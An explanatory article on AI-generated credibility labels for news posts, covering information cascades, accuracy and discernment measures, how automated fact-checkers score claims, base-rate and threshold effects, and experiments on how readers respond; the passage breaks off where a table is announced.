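# AI credibility labels on news posts: effects on belief and sharing when readers influence one another

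## What AI credibility labels are and how their effects are measured

An AI credibility indicator, or AI label, is a machine-generated verdict or score on the truth of a news post, which a platform shows beside the post. Platforms use these labels to limit misinformation, meaning false or misleading information posted with or without intent to deceive. Most posts also show earlier readers' comments and counts of likes and shares, any of which can change what a reader believes or passes on.

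Suppose a post claims that a daily glass of hot lemon water prevents flu. An AI credibility label under the headline reads "likely false". Three earlier readers have rated the post "fake", "fake" and "real", and it has 2,300 likes. The label, the ratings and the likes may each affect whether the next reader believes the post or shares it.

That person starts with a private impression of the claim, formed before she looks at anything else. The AI label adds evidence, but its value depends on how reliable the AI is, which she probably doesn't know. The three commenters saw the same label, so their verdicts may not be independent opinions. The two who wrote "fake" may know something about flu, or they may know nothing and have trusted the label, and she can't tell which from the screen. The one "real" may be the more informative comment, since its writer disagreed with the label.

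The likes are even vaguer, because people like posts for being funny or for coming from a friend. They may still affect sharing. *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which a comment calling an article fake made people less likely to share it, while high engagement counts (the displayed numbers of likes, shares and comments) made them more likely to share a false story. So the comments and the likes under the lemon-water post could well have opposite effects on sharing.

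Social influence is the effect of other people's visible verdicts, comments, likes and shares on a reader. Once a reader leaves a verdict, later readers can see it and be influenced by it. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar setting. In this model, the AI label is a shared signal because the machine computes one verdict per story and every reader sees the same one, whereas private impressions differ from person to person.

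### Labels that are easy to confuse

Human fact-check labels and AI labels both indicate whether a claim is true, but with a human label, a person has looked into the claim and stands behind the verdict. Readers seem to care about this difference. In an article for Indiana University's Luddy School, Bikoff describes an experiment that attributed credibility indicators to fact-checkers, the news media, the general public or AI. The indicators' effect on people's willingness to share varied with the source. According to Lu and colleagues in 2022, who cite the same experiment, the AI indicator reduced the sharing of fake news, but less than the fact-checker indicator did.

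A rating of a whole news site gives every article from that site the same mark, whether or not that article is accurate.

AI credibility labels are most often confused with labels that mark content as AI-made. Those labels identify the origin of a picture or text, which doesn't determine whether a report is true. A true report can have an AI-generated illustration, for example. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, separate process-based labels, which explain how the content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead. In October 2023 they showed 3,223 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image, either unlabelled or with one of four labels. An "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). A "Manipulated" label lowered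 it by 0.27, and a "False" label, credited to independent fact-checkers, lowered it by 0.23. The difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance.

Some readers treat a label saying that AI made a post as a hint that the post is untrue, though it is unclear how many do. *It Works When It Works* reports experiments on political images in which AI labels changed people's beliefs about who had made an image but not their beliefs about whether it was true. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling a headline as AI-generated reduced its perceived accuracy even when the headline was true, apparently because people assumed that AI had invented the whole story. A label about origin can therefore do harm when readers take it as a judgment about truth.

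All the images in the Wittenberg experiments were misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. The design therefore cannot show whether readers became better judges or just more suspicious of everything.

### Why platforms turned to machines

Human fact-checking is slow and scarce. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a high of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, found that coverage had shrunk from the year before in every topic category it tracked.

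*Fact-check?* (2026) draws on a collection of about 118,000 English-language fact-check reports that 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025, an average of fewer than 4,000 a year combined. Only 8.0% of the verdicts were "true", because fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading and look doubtful. As a result, an accurate post almost never gets a label from a human fact-checker confirming it.

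Crowds of volunteers are also slow. On X, contributors to the Community Notes system write notes on posts, and a note goes public once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The median note comes 9.7 hours after the post, according to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025). The first comment that disputes a misleading post with reasons or evidence typically comes after six minutes, but until a note appears, that comment is one among many.

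When only some false posts carry warnings, readers may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody has checked a post and found it accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Lu and colleagues (2022) cite it as a reason to want automated labels, which can cover every post almost as soon as it appears. Automated labels are sometimes wrong, though, and these errors occur at the same scale as the labelling.

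### Marbles and urns

The standard way to explain how people influence one another's judgements is a classroom exercise that Anderson and Holt (1996) described for economics teachers in *Classroom Games*. Centre College's *Information Cascades* lists the equipment as a coin, opaque cups and six marbles. One cup, Urn A, holds two blue marbles and one red. Another, Urn B, holds two red and one blue. The instructor tosses the coin to pick an urn and keeps the result secret. One at a time, students draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and tell the room whether they guess A or B.

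Suppose the first student draws a blue marble. Blue is more common in Urn A, so she announces A, and everyone can work out what she drew. The second student also draws blue and announces A. The third draws red and would announce B on that evidence alone. But he has in effect seen two blue marbles and one red, so A is still the better bet, and he announces A.

The third student would have said A whatever he drew, so the fourth learns nothing from his announcement and is in the same position, as is the fifth. This is an information cascade, in which people follow those before them regardless of their own private impressions. Thirty students can announce A in a row on the evidence of only two marbles. If the urn is really B, there is a one in nine chance that the first two students both draw blue and the whole class becomes confident in the wrong answer, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

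Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people for correct guesses in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, and cascades still formed in most of the rounds where the early announcements favored one answer.

The 2022 experiments by Lu and colleagues follow the same plan as the urn experiment. A story that is either real or fake replaces the urn, a reader's private impression replaces the marble, and a posted verdict replaces the announcement. In the first experiment, Lu and colleagues told participants that half the stories were false, so a story was as likely to be real as fake, just as a coin toss makes each urn equally likely. However, students in the urn experiment know that a marble points to the right urn two times in three, while nobody knows how reliable a reader's hunch is about a claim such as one on lemon water and flu.

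An AI label gives all readers the same piece of evidence, as if the instructor drew one marble before the game and showed it to the whole class. Every guess announced afterward partly reflects that marble, so a student who counts it and then treats each earlier guess as a fresh draw has counted it several times. A central warning of Lu and colleagues' 2026 paper is that agreement in a comment section can reflect either many people's independent evidence or one machine's verdict repeated.

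### The measures

The simplest outcome is judgement accuracy, the share of a reader's "real" or "fake" verdicts that are correct. Researchers also compute accuracy for a group, using the majority verdict of everyone who saw a story. A label can raise individual accuracy without raising group accuracy, because some readers may judge more accurately without changing any majority verdict.

Accuracy has a weakness, which a second measure repairs. Truth discernment is the share of real items a reader calls real minus the share of false items the reader calls real. Take a reader who sees ten real items and ten false ones, and calls seven of the real items and four of the false ones real. Her truth discernment is 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3. Here she is beside two others:

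| Reader | Real items called real | False items called real | Truth discernment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader above | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.3 | 65% |
| A sceptic | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 | 65% |
| A believer in everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 50% |

With equal numbers of real and false items, accuracy and discernment rank readers in the same order, but real feeds are not balanced. If 95 posts in 100 were true, the believer in everything would score 95% on accuracy, our first reader about 70% and the sceptic about 43%, with no change in their habits. Their discernment would stay at 0, 0.3 and 0.3, because it measures how well someone tells true from false, regardless of how trusting they are or how many items are false. However, a label that turned the first reader into the sceptic would leave her discernment unchanged, even though she would stop believing three in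 ten of the true items she reads. Belief in real items and belief in false items are therefore worth examining separately where a study reports both.

Some studies ask people to rate claims on a scale instead of giving yes-or-no answers. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 and calculates discernment by subtracting the average rating for false claims from the average for true ones. A discernment of 0.3 in that study means a difference of 0.3 rating points, so it can't be compared with the 0.3 in the table.

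Sharing discernment is the equivalent measure for behaviour, a reader's average willingness to share real items minus their average willingness to share false ones. Someone who reports a 50% chance of sharing real stories and a 35% chance of sharing false ones has a sharing discernment of 15 percentage points. Researchers measure it separately because belief is a poor predictor of sharing. The review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) reports that the two correlate but can contradict each other, and Wittenberg and colleagues note that people also share things because they are personally relevant or entertaining. Studies nearly always measure hypothetical sharing by asking participants how likely they would be to share an item. Lu and colleagues (2022) defend this method on the ground that stated intentions correlate with real sharing, which partly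 supports it.

To compare results measured on different scales, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual scores. This effect size is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These categories can mislead because d depends on how the outcome is scored. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators When People Are Influenced* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI label that was always right. For the same people making the same judgements, the label's effect was d = 0.35 on the accuracy of single verdicts and d = 1.04 on truth discernment. Single verdicts vary a great deal because each is either right or wrong. A person's discernment score combines sixteen verdicts, which cancels out much of the luck, so the same shift is larger relative to the spread. Comparing a d for single verdicts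 with a d for discernment therefore can't show which of two labels worked better.

AI labels are sometimes wrong, and an average over all posts can then hide most of their effect. In their first 2022 experiment, Lu and colleagues used a model that was right on 30 of 40 stories about COVID-19. The label had no clear effect on readers' accuracy across all 40 stories. It raised accuracy on the stories the model got right (d = 0.15 to 0.17) and significantly lowered it on the 10 the model got wrong, as readers moved towards the model's judgement in both cases.

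Suppose a label raises readers' accuracy by 8 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the average gain is 1 point, and the label looks useless. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the gain is 6.6 points and the label looks like a success, even though readers are equally credulous in both cases. The pooled average mostly reflects the AI's error rate, which researchers choose in an experiment. Lu and colleagues tuned their model to 75% accuracy so that they would have enough wrong verdicts to study.

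Studies report the effects of labels separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In their second 2022 experiment, Lu and colleagues swapped the comparison group for the cases where the AI was wrong so that every effect size would be positive. A positive effect size in those cases therefore means that the label reduced accuracy. Among readers who could see other people's verdicts and saw the label from the start, the label increased accuracy when the AI was right (effect size 0.27) and reduced it when the AI was wrong (0.30).

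## How a machine scores a post and where it errs

The effect of an AI label depends on how often the machine is right and which posts it gets wrong, and both depend on how it reaches a verdict. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) divides the process into four stages: detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. A platform must also set the minimum score for a label to appear.

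### From post to label

Suppose the full lemon-water post reads: "My gran swore by this. A daily glass of hot lemon water prevents flu. Who's in?" Evidence can settle only the middle sentence, and picking it out is called claim detection. The machine may then rank claims, to start with those people most want settled, and compare each with claims that fact-checkers have already checked. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) calls this claim matching. If someone has already checked whether lemon water prevents flu, the machine only has to recognise the same claim in different words, and it can reuse the verdict.

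Without a match, the machine has to look for evidence, usually with an ordinary search engine. Search engines rank pages by relevance, but *Show Me the Work* (2025) points out that a relevant page may not help in reaching a verdict. For a claim about the health effects of lemon water, for example, a page of lemon-water recipes is highly relevant but provides no evidence. Informal wording makes the search harder, according to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), because the wording of the claim then differs more from that of the evidence. A post about "flu" may need a medical paper about "influenza incidence". In the simple design that study tests, a second program reads the retrieved documents and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or contain too little information.

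*Show Me the Work* cites a review in which only 31% of the papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any way of retrieving evidence.

A credibility label usually starts as a number. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, give a language model a post, ask whether the claim is true or false, and take the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the model's next word. If "False" has a probability of 0.60 and "True" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. These probabilities aren't available for most of the commercial models they tested, so they ask those models for a rating from 0 to 100 instead. A platform then divides the scale into bands and could, for example, show "likely false" above 0.8, "likely true" below 0.2, and no label in between.

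### What the machine reads

Naive Bayes is one of the simplest ways to score a post from its wording. Suppose people have sorted 1,000 old posts into 500 false and 500 true. For each word in the lemon-water claim, the program counts how many posts of each kind contain that word.

| Word | False posts containing it | True posts containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevents | 30 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 3 |
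| lemon | 10 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 2 |
| flu | 15 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 0.5 |
| daily, glass, hot, water | as many as true posts | as many as false posts | 1 |

The program starts from the odds that a post is false before anyone has read it, and multiplies them by the ratio for each word:

odds of false = starting odds × 3 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 = starting odds × 3

Half the sorted posts were false, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The resulting odds are 3 to 1, which give a score of 0.75.

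This is Bayes' theorem with one simplification, which gives the method its name. The program treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, although words travel together. If "lemon" and "water" each had a ratio of 2, the program would multiply the odds by 4, even if the two words nearly always appeared in the same posts and so amounted to one clue. Naive Bayes scores therefore tend to be too extreme, even where they put posts in the right order. (Programmers also add one to every count, so that a word that happens never to occur in a true post doesn't send the odds to infinity.)

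The larger problem is that the word counts contain no information about flu. "No evidence that a daily glass of hot lemon water prevents flu" gets nearly the same score as the original claim because it uses nearly the same words. Later classifiers handle word order and context much better, but Truong, Allen and Menczer (2022) note in *Account credibility inference based on news-sharing networks* that they still rely on style, vocabulary and emotion. Developers have to keep retraining them as tactics change, and a language model can now write a falsehood in a style that the classifier rates as credible.

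Truong and colleagues instead judge a post by the links its account has shared. They take ratings from an organisation such as NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, average them over all those links, and apply a cutoff. An account with eight links to a site rated 90 and two links to a site rated 30 averages 78. With a cutoff of 60, the account counts as credible, and a false post from it would too. This score has an advantage over one based on wording, because rewriting the post does not change it.

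Language models also use a poster's record when they can see it. AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and every one rated a claim as more likely false when the poster had two earlier posts rated false. For the models that gave a rating out of 100, the shift was between 1.3 and 7.0 points. This is reasonable when a post's accuracy is unknown, but it also lowers the rating of an accurate post, such as a storm warning, from someone who often lies.

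The pattern of spread is a third input. LoCred, one of Truong and colleagues' methods, gives a suspicion score to accounts already identified as unreliable and passes the score on to whoever reshares them. Suppose an unreliable account starts with a score of 1 and has been reshared ten times, eight times by Ann and twice by Ben. If each step passes on 85% of the score, Ann gets 0.68 and Ben 0.17. Ann's own resharers then get part of hers, and the program repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The method relies on Truong and colleagues' finding that accounts in their data tend to reshare others of similar credibility. It is of little use for a new post from a new account, since nobody has reshared anything yet.

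None of these methods needs any evidence about lemon water. A language model with web search can look for some by writing queries, opening some of the results and basing its verdict on what they contain. Most of its errors then come from the search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 with 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. Failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of the errors, and a chatbot that had found a correct source almost always extracted the correct answer. With search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

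A model may not use the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that changed after their training ended, and counts how often a model opens none of the pages in its search results. The pages can also be misleading. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) edited the evidence to make it misleading, and the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 80% to 17% on English claims. A bigger model may do better, but any checker that relies on evidence is somewhat vulnerable to this.

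### Accuracy in recent tests

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of political claims in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Models without search matched PolitiFact's label on 20% to 42% of claims. The paper cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3 scored nearly 70%, but on the easier task of sorting claims into true and false. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 27% without search, 77% with it, and 92% when the researchers also supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

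The 77% is generous because GPT-4o with search was often looking up a verdict that already existed. In 46% of its answers, it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. But the scoring was also strict. A model lost the point for calling a "Pants on Fire" claim "False", a difference that no reader of a two-word label would notice.

Other tests of disputed or invented claims gave results close to that figure. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a step-by-step checker with live search, scored 76.4%, compared with 52.0% for the small model Qwen3-4B without evidence. In Xu, Jin and colleagues' *LiveFact* (2026), which covers news from November 2025, the best of 22 models scored 72.4%. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods in July 2026, and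 the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, such as those that repeated the false story and put doubts in the sixth paragraph. These tests define a correct answer differently, so their agreement is partly luck.

Scores are higher on plain questions about the news. In Suzgun and colleagues' multiple-choice test, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% and Grok 4 got 95.0%. Even the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. The same chatbots scored far lower, between 19% and 70%, when a question contained a subtle false premise. This is worrying for credibility labels because false posts often present a false premise confidently.

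A model's error rate also depends on whether researchers count false claims or answers that contain at least one. *NewsBench* (2026) ran four models with search on 3,135 news prompts. GPT-5.5 passed the factual accuracy check on 91.1% of answers. Claude Opus 4.7 made at least one false claim in 41.1% of its answers, but it made 17 claims per answer and only 4.3% of them were false. A label with a paragraph of explanation has many more chances to be wrong than one that says only "likely false". Accuracy also depends on the type of evidence. When GPT-5.5 checked scientific claims against tables and figures in *SciTrue* (2026), it scored 84.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

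Accuracy also varies by language. Suzgun and colleagues' chatbots averaged 79% on questions in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated the false claim 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, a difference Lin and Blachez attribute to the sources available in each language. Shah found that machine-translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost in those languages.

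Human fact-checkers don't agree perfectly either, which limits what any of these scores can mean. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared the verdicts of Grok, the chatbot built into X, with those of professional fact-checkers. In an updated version cited by *Fact-check?*, Grok matched a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, about as often as the fact-checkers matched one another (59.3%). Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false.

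The NPR and NewsGuard tests used only false claims, so they measure missed falsehoods (false posts that the machine labels true or leaves unlabelled) but not false flags (true posts that the machine labels false). A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score on these tests, even though the rate of false flags matters most on a real feed.

### When most posts are true

Suppose a checker correctly classifies 75% of true posts and 75% of false posts, and a platform runs it on 1,000 posts, of which 50 are false (a base rate of 5%). The checker flags about 38 of the false posts and misses the other 12. It also flags a quarter of the 950 true posts, or about 238. Only 38 of its 276 flags, about 14%, are correct.

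| Checker's accuracy | False posts in 1,000 | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 500 | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| 75% | 50 | about 38 | about 238 | about 14% |
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 95% | 50 | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |

The naive Bayes score also depends on the share of false posts in the feed. The words of the lemon-water post multiplied the odds that it was false by 3, which gave a probability of 0.75 because half of the sorted posts were false. In a feed with 50 false posts and 950 true ones, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, or a probability of about 0.14. The same post, scored with the same word counts, now looks probably true instead of probably false.

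Experiments tend to resemble the rows with 500 false posts. The first 2022 experiment by Lu and colleagues used equal numbers of real and fake stories and a model that was 75% accurate. If the model erred equally often on both kinds of story, a participant who believed a "false" verdict was right three times in four. On a feed where 5% of posts are false, a reader who believed the same model's "false" verdicts would be wrong about six times in seven. An experiment can therefore measure how strongly people follow a label and still greatly overstate how well following it would serve them on a platform.

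If 5% of posts are false, a checker that correctly classifies 95% of both true and false posts will still be wrong about half the posts it flags. For nine flags in ten to be right, a checker that caught 95% of false posts could wrongly flag no more than about one true post in 180.

The 5% is only an illustration. The base rate that matters is the one among posts that reach the checker, so a platform can partly control it. *Fact-check?* looked at posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Among the 19,042 posts that got a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. The split is approximate because it relies on Grok's own verdicts, but using Perplexity's judgements on a sample of 600 queries as the reference gave almost the same figure. A checker that answers when somebody is already suspicious therefore works under conditions close to those in the experiments,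 unlike one that labels every post in the feed. Ranking claims before checking them helps for the same reason, as long as the ranking moves more false claims to the front.

### Calibration and the threshold

A score is calibrated if it matches how often posts with that score are false. For example, 80% of the posts that a calibrated checker scores at 0.8 are false. Calibration is different from the ability to tell true and false posts apart. A checker that gave every false post 0.60 and every true post 0.55 would rank them perfectly, but it would flag them all if the cutoff were 0.5.

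Something similar happens across languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tested models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Half the claims were true, but several models leaned strongly towards one verdict in some languages. Such a model can have low accuracy when it may only need a different cutoff. The study therefore compares models by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. To report accuracy, it sets a cutoff for each language on 750 of the claims and applies it unchanged to the other 750, because a cutoff nearly always looks better than it is on the claims used to choose it. AlDahoul and Zaki measure a model's lean more directly, with a prompt that contains no claim.

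Scores lose their calibration when the share of false posts changes. As the lemon-water example showed, a score that is accurate where half the posts are false is much too high where only 5% are. A platform that calibrated its scores in a quiet month would have to recalibrate them if an epidemic or an election changed the mix of posts.

The threshold is a decision about costs. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a post is false. If the platform flags the post, it makes a false flag with probability 1 − *p*. If it doesn't, it misses a falsehood with probability *p*. Flagging is the better choice when

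*p* × cost of a missed falsehood > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false flag

If a false flag and a missed falsehood do equal harm, the threshold for flagging a post is a 0.5 probability that it is false. If a false flag does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.8. Data cannot determine how to weigh these harms, and a platform might reasonably weigh them differently for a post about a celebrity's divorce than for one about insulin doses.

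Raising the threshold makes flags rarer and more reliable. Suppose a higher threshold on the same 1,000 posts flags 20 of the 50 false posts and 10 true ones. Two-thirds of the flags are now right, up from 14%. But 30 false posts now carry no warning, so the implied truth effect can make more false posts seem credible. A single threshold can also produce more false flags for one political party's posts than for another's.

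### Partly true, or too early to tell

A score of 0.5 can mean that a claim is partly true or that the machine has no evidence either way. "Hot lemon water helps with flu" is partly true, since a warm drink may soothe a sore throat without affecting the virus. A report of an explosion ten minutes ago is an example of missing evidence, since it may be entirely true or entirely false. A checker needs extra verdicts to distinguish these cases. PolitiFact's scale has "Half true" for partial truth, and DeVerna and colleagues added "Not enough information" for missing evidence.

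According to *Fact-check?*, Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the 24,439 posts it answered about. Perplexity checked a sample of these mixed posts and rated 100 of the 167 claims it could resolve as accurate. A platform with only two labels would have had to label every mixed post "true" or "false".

Evidence is most often missing just after an event. For *LiveFact*, Xu and colleagues gathered evidence on 737 news events from three days before the headline, the day itself and three days after. Human reviewers then decided which of 4,392 claims could be settled with the evidence available on each date. "Ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of claims with the earliest evidence, 36% on the day of the headline and 34% three days later. Most of the claims in that final 34% had been written to be ambiguous. The more capable models recognised that many claims were impossible to verify with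 the earliest evidence.

DeVerna and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Their models typically answered "Not enough information" on fewer than 10% of claims, and often on the wrong ones. But their test was poorly suited to showing whether models hold back when evidence is missing, because the relevant fact-check was missing for only about 3% of claims. The difference may also come from the set-up of *LiveFact*, which gives the model a fixed set of dated evidence and includes "ambiguous" as one of three ordinary answers.

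Chatbots in daily use have become much less likely to decline to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises NewsGuard audits in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts about controversial news in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same year, the share of answers that spread a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Web search let the chatbots answer questions about recent events, correctly or not. In early 2026, Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts in the *Fact-check?* data.

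Declining to answer can also be an error, however. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots so often declined to answer on topics that Beijing considers sensitive. Plenty of evidence was available in those cases, and a useful checker declines when the evidence is thin, whatever the topic.

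During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, chatbots gave confident answers too early. Al-Monitor (2025) describes a study in which Grok judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv to be apparently real. Grok and Perplexity also both confirmed a false story that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated misinformation about fake content before, and even after, it published its own checks. Its benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

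### Authors who write around the checker

People who post falsehoods can adapt to the label. Whoever wrote the lemon-water post could reword it as "Since I started on hot lemon water every morning I haven't had flu once." This removes the word "prevents", and if the new words are neutral, the naive Bayes odds drop from 3:1 to 1:1. Claim detection may also miss the new sentence because it is a personal story that nobody can refute, although readers will take the same message from it. A poster who can see the label can keep trying new versions until one passes.

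Claim matching and language models cope better with a simple paraphrase, since they compare meanings. An author can still get round the other inputs by opening a new account with no record, or by arranging reshares from respectable accounts. If the checker searches the web, the obvious target is the evidence it finds. The Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, cited by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when a subject has many dubious sources and few reliable ones. In Lin and Blachez's Mandarin audit, Microsoft's Copilot cited an article from AmigoNews.net to support a false story about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. The site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that, according to the French government's agency against foreign interference, are run by employees of Chinese state media.

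## What an AI label does to a reader who judges alone

If the lemon-water post had no ratings or likes, the reader would have only her own impression and the label "likely false" to judge it by. Experiments on readers in this position measure the label's effect before other people's opinions can add to or cancel it.

### Why readers follow a machine or ignore it

Researchers have three competing accounts of how a reader might treat the label. In one, people assume machines are accurate and neutral, a tendency called the machine heuristic. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which people perceived AI as objective. If the reader thinks this way, a verdict credited to an AI should persuade her at least as well as the same verdict credited to a person.

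Another explanation is distrust, since people who have seen a machine make mistakes may stop listening to it, even on subjects where it is reliable. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) mentions one form of this, the false alarm effect, in which inaccurate alerts make people sceptical of later warnings.

Readers may also use the label as a substitute for thinking. Checking a claim about flu takes effort, and someone scrolling through a feed has little to spare, so she accepts the label's verdict instead. If so, she would probably follow wrong verdicts about as readily as right ones, especially on subjects where she has no view of her own, and would learn nothing that helps her judge the next post.

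The machine heuristic is a poor predictor of how readers respond to warnings on news. Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019), in *Trust It or Not*, showed 552 Americans political headlines, half of them fake. Everyone except a control group saw a warning on each fake headline, which read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com" or "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm". Of those who saw the fact-checkers' names, 40% said they trusted the warning a lot or a great deal, compared with 25% of those who saw the algorithm warning.

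The evidence on distrust is less direct. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Matters*, told 968 people that an AI system for spotting fake news was "pretty unreliable" during one half of the task and "pretty reliable" during the other. Average trust in the system was 4.52 out of 7 when it was described as unreliable and 5.21 when it was described as reliable. The labels were equally accurate in both halves, so participants were reacting to what they had been told about the system. The experiment can't show whether trust falls further when readers catch a mistake themselves.

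The shortcut account has better support. In the 2019 experiment by Seo and colleagues, the fact-checkers' warning raised correct answers from 56% to 62% and cut "unsure" answers from 29% to 22%. These similar changes suggest that the warning mainly changed the answers of people who had no firm view. When the same people judged new headlines without warnings a few minutes later, the gain disappeared.

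In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues gave 99 people two versions of a chatbot to help them judge posts. One version opened with a verdict, for example that the post probably contained misinformation, and the other only offered to help. Participants were right 82% of the time with the verdict and 76% without it. They also sent slightly fewer messages per post when the chatbot gave a verdict (1.14 versus 1.29).

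A reader who has already judged a post for herself is harder to sway. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on people who received AI advice. Two were about misinformation, and the rest were about tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and people switched to its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those.

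Per 100 cases, people therefore corrected about 7 errors (34% of 21) and gave up about 3 right answers (20% of 13), a net gain of between 4 and 5. They would have gained 8 by always following the AI, and 21 by following it only when it was right. People are somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but they lose most of the possible benefit by sticking to their first answer. Readers may resist a label less if it appears with the post, before they have committed to an answer.

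### ChatGPT's checks on 40 political headlines

DeVerna and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) tested AI-written fact checks on 2,159 people chosen to match the US population. Everyone saw the same 40 real headlines about American politics. Half were true and half were false, with equal numbers favouring each party. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. The researchers kept these questions apart because asking people about accuracy can change what they share.

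Each half had four conditions. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group saw a check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, a third could click to reveal the same check, and a fourth saw checks written by people. To produce the AI checks, the researchers told ChatGPT that they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. They sorted its answers into "true", "false" and "unsure".

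ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It gave uncertain verdicts on the other two false headlines and on 13 of the true ones, and it labeled the remaining four true headlines false.

On average, these checks did not improve people's judgment. Truth discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw the checks than in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 1). Among people who could choose whether to see them, it was 0.3 points lower than in the control group. Sharing discernment changed by less than one point in either condition.

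The checks written by people raised truth discernment by 18 points (d = 0.50) and sharing discernment by 9 (d = 0.35). Nearly all of this came from greater belief in true headlines and greater willingness to share them. These checks differed from ChatGPT's in more than their author, so the results don't show that readers listen to humans and ignore machines. The human checks opened by saying plainly whether the claim was true or false and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT hedged on most of the true headlines. Readers also weren't told that people had written the human checks, and that group answered a year after the control group. The most likely reason the human checks worked better is that they gave clear and correct verdicts on true news.

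The averages for ChatGPT obscure several effects that go in opposite directions. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who always saw the checks and the control group.

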